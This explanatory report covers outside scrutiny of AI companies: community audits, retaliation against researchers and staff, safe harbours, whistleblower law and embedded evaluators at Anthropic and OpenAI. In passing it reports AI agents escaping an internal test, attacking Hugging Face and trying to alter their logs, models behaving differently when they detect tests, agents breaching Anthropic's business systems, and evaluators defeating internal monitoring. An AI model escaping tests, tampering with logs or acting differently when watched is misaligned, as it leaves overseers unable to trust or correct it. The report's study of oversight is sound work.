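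For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops with 22 public school educators on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu. Public schools there must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and most participants already used AI in their teaching. One had asked ChatGPT to organize the traditional stories her class would read, and noticed that it had mixed up two tales about the hero Maui. Others complained of missing punctuation in Hawaiian words, hula skirts in every picture, and history told from the American government's point of view. The researchers sorted the complaints into five groups: false information, shallow treatment, Western viewpoints, lack of diversity, and the presentation of a living culture as a thing of the past.

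The researchers also showed the teachers some answers they had collected from ChatGPT and Gemini. One was a maths puzzle for ten-year-olds in Honolulu, in which three friends go pineapple picking. The teachers disliked it because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi. The puzzle's numbers also require one of the children to have picked 4.8 pineapples. A routine check of the arithmetic would catch that error, but it would catch the problem with pineapple picking only if someone who knew the islands had told the checkers to look for it.

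This is the best argument for community audits, but it rests on examples. The workshops were meant to design auditing tools, and the researchers did not run a standard test alongside them to see what it missed. Three researchers coded the transcripts and discussed their differences, which helps establish what the teachers said but doesn't show how often ChatGPT mixes up the Maui stories. Someone could find out by repeating the request 100 times and having another teacher who knows the stories check the answers, much as the Gujarat engineers measured the same chimneys again.

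*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop for 16 queer people at an AI conference. Four groups each had half an hour to look for harms in one type of system, such as a therapy chatbot for queer teenagers or software that removes sexual images from social media. The participants worried that a chatbot trained on transcripts of therapy sessions would learn old ideas of queerness as an illness, and that image filters would treat drag performers as pornography. They also pointed out that a flawed chatbot may be better than nothing for a teenager who can't safely see a therapist, which a count of bad answers wouldn't show.

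The groups examined descriptions of systems rather than actual products, so somebody still has to test the risks they identified. Pranav and colleagues write that they cannot show that their method finds harms technical audits miss, because they did not compare the two. They add that the worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar answers. The participants also worked in AI, unlike most of the people these systems affect.

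### Why volunteers' reports can't give a failure rate

A watchdog could ask thousands of users to send in bad answers from an AI product, and it would probably learn about problems that no tester had imagined. But it couldn't tell from these reports how common the problems are, because people don't report a random sample of their conversations.

Suppose users receive 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. They report half of the harmful answers (500) and one in 200 of the harmless ones (495), so about half of the reports describe real harm. A watchdog that treated the reports as a representative sample of all answers would put the failure rate at about 50% instead of 1%.

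Reports can also undercount failures. A pupil who has never heard the Maui stories won't notice that ChatGPT has confused them, and someone who gets dangerous advice they wanted has little reason to complain. So the 3 ÷ *n* rule doesn't apply when 300 volunteers report nothing, because they may have missed a failure, chosen not to report it, or never asked the relevant question.

Some researchers solve part of this by recording everything. The Markup, a news organisation, recruited a panel of people to install a browser that tracked what Facebook and YouTube showed them. The recordings give a proper denominator, but the people who agree to be tracked may not be typical, and researchers can't control what they ask. With invented accounts, researchers can control what is asked but can't see what real users are shown. A sensible watchdog would use volunteers' reports to decide what to test and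 then run the test itself.

### Promises that product tests cannot reach

All of these methods examine a released product's output. They can produce evidence against a company's claims about that output; for example, an outsider could in principle have rerun the dishonesty test behind the dispute over Grok Code Fast 1. They can't show that a company ran the tests it promised before release, protected its model's weights from theft or told its board about a warning. A chatbot can behave well even if the company skipped all of these steps and was lucky. Conversations with ChatGPT also couldn't have revealed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents escaped from an internal test.

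Even in released products, some of the worst failures are off limits to outside testers. The McGill team left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status, and the Reuters reporters did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts. Biological weapons are also harder to test for, because a reporter who can recognise a picture of a colleague in a bikini can't judge whether a recipe for a pathogen would work, and she shouldn't try it to find out.

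## Retaliation against people who check technology companies

Anyone who tests a chatbot needs an account, which the company can close. A company can also sue a critic or fire an employee who talks to outsiders. These acts are retaliation only if the company did them because someone checked, testified or reported. Companies nearly always give another reason, and outsiders can rarely prove the real one.

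### Facebook closes researchers' accounts

In 2020 researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them. Their project, the Ad Observatory, published the adverts with targeting details that Facebook's own archive left out. That October, Facebook told the researchers to stop. In August 2021 it closed the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who led the work, and of others on the team, and ended their access to its research tools.

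Facebook said it was protecting privacy. It argued that the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and that a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required a strict privacy programme. But those people were advertisers, whose names appear on the adverts they pay to show. Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research, and Facebook conceded that it had not been obliged to close the accounts.

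Facebook had reason to be nervous, because an academic's app had supplied the data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which led to that settlement. But Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had examined the extension's code and found that it respected users' privacy. Facebook could have asked for a similar review before closing anything.

### X sues the Center for Countering Digital Hate

Two years before it tested ChatGPT with imaginary teenagers, CCDH reported that hate speech was spreading on X. X sued in July 2023, alleging that CCDH had collected posts in breach of X's terms, used another organisation's login to reach data held by an analytics company, and picked out the worst examples to scare off advertisers. X claimed losses of tens of millions of dollars.

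Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X wanted compensation for what advertisers did after reading the reports, but it had not sued for defamation, so it never had to prove that the reports were false. California law lets judges dismiss suits like this early and makes the plaintiff pay the other side's legal costs. X appealed the dismissal.

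CCDH won, but only after defending itself for eight months. The ruling did not give researchers a general right to collect posts automatically. X's contract claim failed largely because of the kind of damages X sought, so a company that sued only over what the data collection cost it might do better.

### OpenAI subpoenas its critics

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued to challenge its restructuring, and OpenAI used the case to demand documents from people who were not part of it. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, describes how a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had three full-time employees, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, which California was still debating.

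Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also received a subpoena. He said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He wrote that Encode had supported Musk in the case without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments, so the question about funding was fair. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money if OpenAI had simply asked.

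The demand Johnston describes is worse for a watchdog than the legal bill. A former employee who hears that OpenAI is seeking the names of the group's contacts has a good reason not to call, whatever OpenAI meant to do with the names.

Encode refused to hand over any documents and told OpenAI that Musk did not fund it. By October 2025, Encode had heard nothing more. Other groups may have suffered more. *Anonymous Sources*, a set of case studies from AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that more than seven nonprofits received subpoenas and that one of them lost its insurance coverage. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer's conduct and said that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career".

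### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said in a public statement that a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not publicly specified the violations.

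The three researchers give different accounts of OpenAI's reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it never did. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with two other critics of the company.

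Koch and his co-authors stress that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an independent evaluator. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of why the company dismissed anyone, because the investigation must have started before the signing.

Even a company that welcomes evaluators needs rules about what staff may tell them, and Korbak could have broken one while doing his job. Wang's case seems unrelated to METR. But two of the three worked closely with outsiders and say they lost their jobs for it. An independent investigator could compare the dismissals with OpenAI's treatment of other staff who broke the same rules. If those people got a warning, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker.

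In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and in November it announced an access agreement with METR. They also feared that colleagues would now keep quiet, which is harder to check.

OpenAI has lost safety staff in disputed circumstances before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher in 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says he had earlier received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure.

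In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) observe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders can't easily rule out retaliation either. Large companies sometimes dismiss safety staff for ordinary reasons, and these cases would look much the same from outside if OpenAI were telling the truth.

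### Cathedral and the limits of legitimate testing

Some testers go further than a company has agreed to. Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, used AI agents to test Anthropic's systems under the company's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. The agents got in within 12 hours through business software supplied by another company, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

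凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's coverage, describes the dispute. Cathedral, an AI startup, reached Anthropic's meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. It said the breach showed how badly defences lag behind new methods of attack, and that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached model weights, code or customers' conversations with the models. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following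 the bounty rules and not being honest about everything it had done inside the systems.

Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's findings for the Washington Post, thought that they were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Cathedral can be right about the flaw and still have broken the rules. It also sells protection against this kind of attack, so it gains from an alarming result.

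Anthropic's response was not obviously retaliation. It closed the access route and publicly criticised Cathedral, as any company might after strangers read its staff's salary details. But Anthropic both writes the bounty rules and decides who has followed them, which makes things difficult for other testers. A tester who keeps strictly to those rules may never reach the weak point a thief would use.

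### Four kinds of pressure

Companies can make checking costly in several ways:

| Method | Examples | What the checker may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | Facebook and the NYU team | The data and tools needed for the work |
| Legal cost | X's lawsuit, OpenAI's subpoenas | Money and months of staff time, even after winning |
| Dismissal | OpenAI's safety researchers, if their account is right | Salary, shares and perhaps a career in the industry |
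| Pressure on funders | OpenAI's demands for funding information | Donors, insurers and the privacy of supporters |

The evidence is weakest for pressure on funders. OpenAI asked who paid its critics, and one group lost its insurance, but there is no evidence in these cases that a donor withdrew.

None of these people suffered violence. In India, a minister's brother had an auditor abducted, and people who requested official records have been murdered. Losing a Facebook account is trivial by comparison, but losing a job in AI may not be, because staff often hold much of their pay in company shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

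Milder methods may also work better for the company than abduction, which is a crime and embarrasses everyone connected with it. A subpoena can occupy a three-person nonprofit for weeks without giving the police a crime to investigate or most newspapers a story.

### Why nobody knows the retaliation rate

A list of cases shows that people who check sometimes suffer for it, but not how often. For that, we would need:

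retaliation rate = people punished for checking ÷ people who checked

Nobody knows how many people check AI companies' claims, because most people who test a chatbot or question a system card never record it anywhere. The number who face retaliation is uncertain too, because it depends on motives that companies dispute. Threats can also lower the rate of retaliation by driving away people a company would otherwise have punished.

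A company can have a low retaliation rate because it has frightened off most of the people who would have tested its products. Suppose 200 people test one company's products and it closes four of their accounts in response, a retaliation rate of 2%. A second company has a reputation for suing, so 195 of the 200 people who would have tested its products decide not to. The other five work for large newspapers, whose lawyers the company would rather avoid, so it leaves them alone and its retaliation rate is zero.

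The Fair Food Program can do better because its investigators interview so many of the workers. No organisation has similar access to the staff of AI companies.

A survey can at least reach employees who kept quiet. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed silent in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing shares.

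The headline overstates how much the survey was about safety. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so a worker who didn't challenge an inflated sales claim would count. The survey also measured fear, and people can overestimate the danger of speaking up. Workers with a grievance are more likely to answer, so a result this high is weak evidence unless the agency recruited a representative group. The survey makes it plausible that silence is common, but it doesn't show how often companies punish anyone.

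Insiders who speak out seem increasingly to do so anonymously. AIWI selected 30 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety, and says they outnumber all the named cases it has documented over almost a decade. Fear could explain this, but so could growth in the industry and in the number of reporters covering it.

Anonymous sources have revealed things that no test of a released product could. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it had cut safety evaluations from months to days. Such sources may not stay anonymous. According to one anonymous source in AIWI's collection, OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and gave it news articles to work out who had seen the leaked information. Companies have a legitimate interest in finding someone who sells trade secrets, but the same tool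 would also identify someone who reported a skipped safety test.

### Safe harbours for testers

A safe harbour is a company's advance promise not to punish people who test its products in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers for two such promises. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits if they followed agreed rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts and provide an independent review if the company suspended one.

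Testers need both a legal safe harbour, which protects them from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects their accounts. A researcher checking whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack has to make the same request as a criminal, and a company's filters check only the request, so they can't distinguish the two. Without a technical safe harbour, a company that has promised never to sue can still end the research by closing the researcher's account.

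No leading developer offered both in full when the proposal appeared. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI had extended its protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, though it left the scope unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published standard wording that any AI developer can adopt. Anthropic's bounty programme invites security testing, but Cathedral's experience shows how quickly a company and a tester can disagree about whether the tester kept to the terms. Under the 2024 proposal, someone other than the company could judge such disputes.

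A safe harbour for academics excludes the Reuters reporters who tested Grok, and probably excludes CCDH too. It also does little for a user who comes across a dangerous answer and posts it online, because she never agreed to any rules and did not tell the company first.

### Whistleblower rules

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed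 her anyway.

That last rule addresses the problem of motive, since the company knows its reasons and the employee usually doesn't. But the protection doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not have qualified by themselves, though reporting the same concern to his manager might have. It also doesn't cover contractors, or employees in other jobs who notice something by chance.

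Sayidali and colleagues criticise the Act's high threshold for catastrophic risk. They overlook that an employee can also report a breach of the Act without predicting a disaster. Still, their objection holds for dangers that don't involve a breach. For example, someone at OpenAI who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack would have struggled to argue that it threatened 50 lives.

They prefer the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the conduct was legal. A version that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill would also protect contractors. Congress had passed neither by August. Neither would protect people who check a company without working for it.

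### Rights of access in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some outside researchers a right to data that a company would rather not share. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must let researchers study their public data. Since October 2025, researchers attached to a research organisation can also apply to a national regulator for internal data. Their research must concern risks to the EU, and they must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of commercial interests.

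In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine is more than a hundred times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. In the CCDH case, by contrast, X had gone to court over how researchers obtained its data.

The EU's Digital Services Act would have given the NYU team a stronger claim against Facebook, at least for research on European risks. It does much less for people checking AI developers, because it applies to large platforms and search engines, not to AI models as such. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office examine a model and appoint independent experts to help, but gives other researchers no right to do the same.

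Ordinary users have the least protection. A 2016 federal law bars American companies from using their standard terms to forbid honest reviews, and California's law against suits that punish speech protects anyone a company sues there. But neither law stops a company from closing the account of a user who keeps asking its chatbot forbidden questions, and SB 53's ban on retaliation doesn't cover a user who reports an incident to the state.

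## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from tests that no user or journalist could have watched. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit a few embedded evaluators, who work for independent organisations but have some of the access that company staff have. The two companies differ in how much access they give the evaluators and how much they let them tell the public.

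### Why asking a model questions is not enough

The argument for inside access is older than these arrangements. Stephen Casper and colleagues made it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), when most outside auditors could only send a model prompts and read its answers. They distinguished three kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can examine | A question it helps to answer |
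|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to prompts | Does the model refuse this request? |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations | Could someone easily remove the refusal? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results and other records | Did the company run the test it promised? |

An auditor with black-box access has to guess which prompts will make a model misbehave. If it misbehaves only when a prompt contains one odd phrase, she could send a million prompts without including that phrase. With white-box access, she can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer. She can also train a copy of the model a little further. Suppose the copy then explains an attack the model had always refused to discuss, and the extra training did not contain the answer. The information must already have been in the weights, and a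 thief who stole them could extract it too.

Models can also detect tests. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, found in earlier work with OpenAI that models behave differently when they detect one. Suppose a chatbot refuses 3,000 dangerous requests in a row. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, its failure rate on such requests is probably below 0.1%, but that may hold only when the requests look like a test.

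Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that evaluators have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release, although the company may have been using earlier versions internally for a long time. Much also depends on whether the company's monitors cover all of its work. Apollo would gain business if companies accepted this argument, but the Hugging Face attack supports it, because the attack came from an unmonitored internal test.

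Other recent evidence supports giving evaluators access to a company's records and systems. In October 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research reported that they had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*, and a METR employee had found several at Anthropic in March. Nobody could have found these weaknesses by chatting with a released product. Outsiders have had fewer chances to show what they could find in the weights of a leading company's model.

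### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company kept its safety commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR was the first to receive this access, in October. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to read the material and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

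Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it may require narrow redactions.

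According to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. None of the state laws described earlier requires embedded evaluators, so Anthropic could presumably end METR's access. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has signed the White House accord on independent evaluators, but it could honour that by working with another evaluator.

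METR had already shown that it was willing to criticise Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions poorly framed, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

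The next Risk Report, in August, shows more clearly what inside access can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Only someone who had read both versions could know that the public statement, though not false, sounded more certain than the private one.

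METR also disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold for automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed that threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It is hard to call such redactions "narrow". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, since the assessment was about how Anthropic does its research and a competitor would have wanted to read nearly all of it.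 METR could at least state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Their tasks are narrower than the promise suggested. The table draws on Transluce's own announcement and on Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other three:

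| Organisation | What it is assessing | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring systems; some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its actions, monitoring records |
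| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |

METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The evaluators will publish what they asked for and what OpenAI refused.

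Transluce controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The restriction on internal models is more worrying, because the worst known incident mainly involved an internal model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it could not tell the public.

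Apollo Research has sent a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who want to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may make the models safer, but it's a poor way to find out whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

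These pilots are too new to have produced public findings. Transluce's summary of its terms covers how to escalate a dispute, but not whether either side can end the pilot early. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An evaluator that hopes for broader access after a pilot ends has a reason to soften its criticism in the pilot report.

### What inside access adds to documents

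Readers of a system card see the results the company chose to publish. An evaluator inside the company may be able to choose which records to examine. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 internal tests, and its monitors were off during 20 of them. An evaluator who picks 150 records at random has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 20. If the company picks the 150, the chance may be zero. OpenAI limited the investigation of the Hugging Face attack to a week in July, which excluded the earlier warnings. In the new assessment, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run.

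Evaluators can use logs to answer questions that documents leave open. When the Midas Project asked Google about Deep Think, Google said it had carried out additional evaluations. An evaluator with access to dated test records could have checked this quickly and judged whether the tests were any good. Logs can be targets for tampering, though, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter theirs. METR has since argued that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

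Evaluators can also examine models that the public never sees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR still queried the models rather than inspecting their weights, but it could study models that employees were already using.

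An insider could in principle check that the company tested the same model it is now selling, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. She could compute a fingerprint of the file that the testers used and compare it with the fingerprint of the file now running on the company's servers. Matching fingerprints would show that the weights are the same. She would also have to compare the filters and hidden instructions, which can change a product's behaviour without changing the model. None of the four organisations at OpenAI has this checking as its main task.

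Staff interviews may be the most valuable addition, because employees know things that aren't in the records. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx believes only two of the four organisations are allowed to talk to OpenAI's staff. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages.

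Even Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps an evaluator who knows whom to ask for, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to report something quietly, particularly after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. The Fair Food Program's investigators, by contrast, can talk to workers out of supervisors' hearing.

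Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the logs before publishing that. The rule fairly protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether testimony against it is published. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publish the refusal.

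### Four levels of assurance

With so many different arrangements, a company could advertise a short visit as an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, tried to prevent this confusion in January, before either programme existed. They define an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. They also want auditors to compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They then define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves:

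| Level | What the auditor sees and takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for leading models |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
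| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, across the company's systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Takes almost nothing on trust | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The middle and top levels differ most clearly when a company is dishonest. An auditor at AAL-2 might read every test record she asked for and still miss a test that the company ran on computers it never mentioned. At AAL-4 she would have to rule out such hidden tests, perhaps by accounting for all the company's computing hardware. Nobody yet knows how to do this without exposing secrets the company is entitled to keep.

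By these definitions, Transluce's pilot looks like AAL-1, since OpenAI chooses most of what Transluce sees and the pilot covers one set of tests. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, because METR compared the company's public and private accounts and assessed how it does research. Neither could rule out deception. These placements are rough, and an evaluator should publish its own level along with its findings.

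Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire once their assumptions no longer hold, because a company can change a model within days of an audit. They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from lax auditing firms. Government would have to approve its standards. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which stand to benefit from a market in AI audits. But an organisation that wanted only easy business would be unlikely to ask for a regulator that could shut it out of that market.

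### Can evaluators be independent of their hosts?

Gyges argues that METR is not independent of AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties could disqualify an accountant. METR also gets free use of models, which is worth money, and Gyges traces $10 million of its funding through a RAND Corporation programme to a grant-maker whose main backers have invested in Anthropic.

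Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced METR's terms, and he offers no good evidence for his claim that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors was a malicious lie. His point about power is stronger, because Anthropic can probably dismiss its evaluators, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

METR's best reply is its record. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it does not need Anthropic's money, and it has publicly contradicted the company more than once. Those criticisms show that METR is willing to report bad news, but nobody has back-checked its work to find what it missed or decided not to pursue. The organisations at OpenAI cannot easily back-check one another, since OpenAI has given them mostly different questions.

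The conflict of interest is plainer at Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also chose as an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. In the Gujarat experiment, pollution auditors reported far more accurately once the factories no longer chose or paid them, which suggests that Anthropic is right. Accenture also earns its money by helping businesses adopt AI, so an alarming report would be awkward for its other work. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose such financial relationships, and that people wait before moving between an AI company and its auditor.

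### Secrets, staff and missing users

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and they later probed its computer systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the company's own devices can reduce the risk, but this arrangement doesn't help the public if the company redacts the evidence afterwards.

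One compromise is to show the full report to someone who can act on it. Transluce's full findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release but has no known staff of its own. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes see the full reports too, which would help keep a board from ignoring them.

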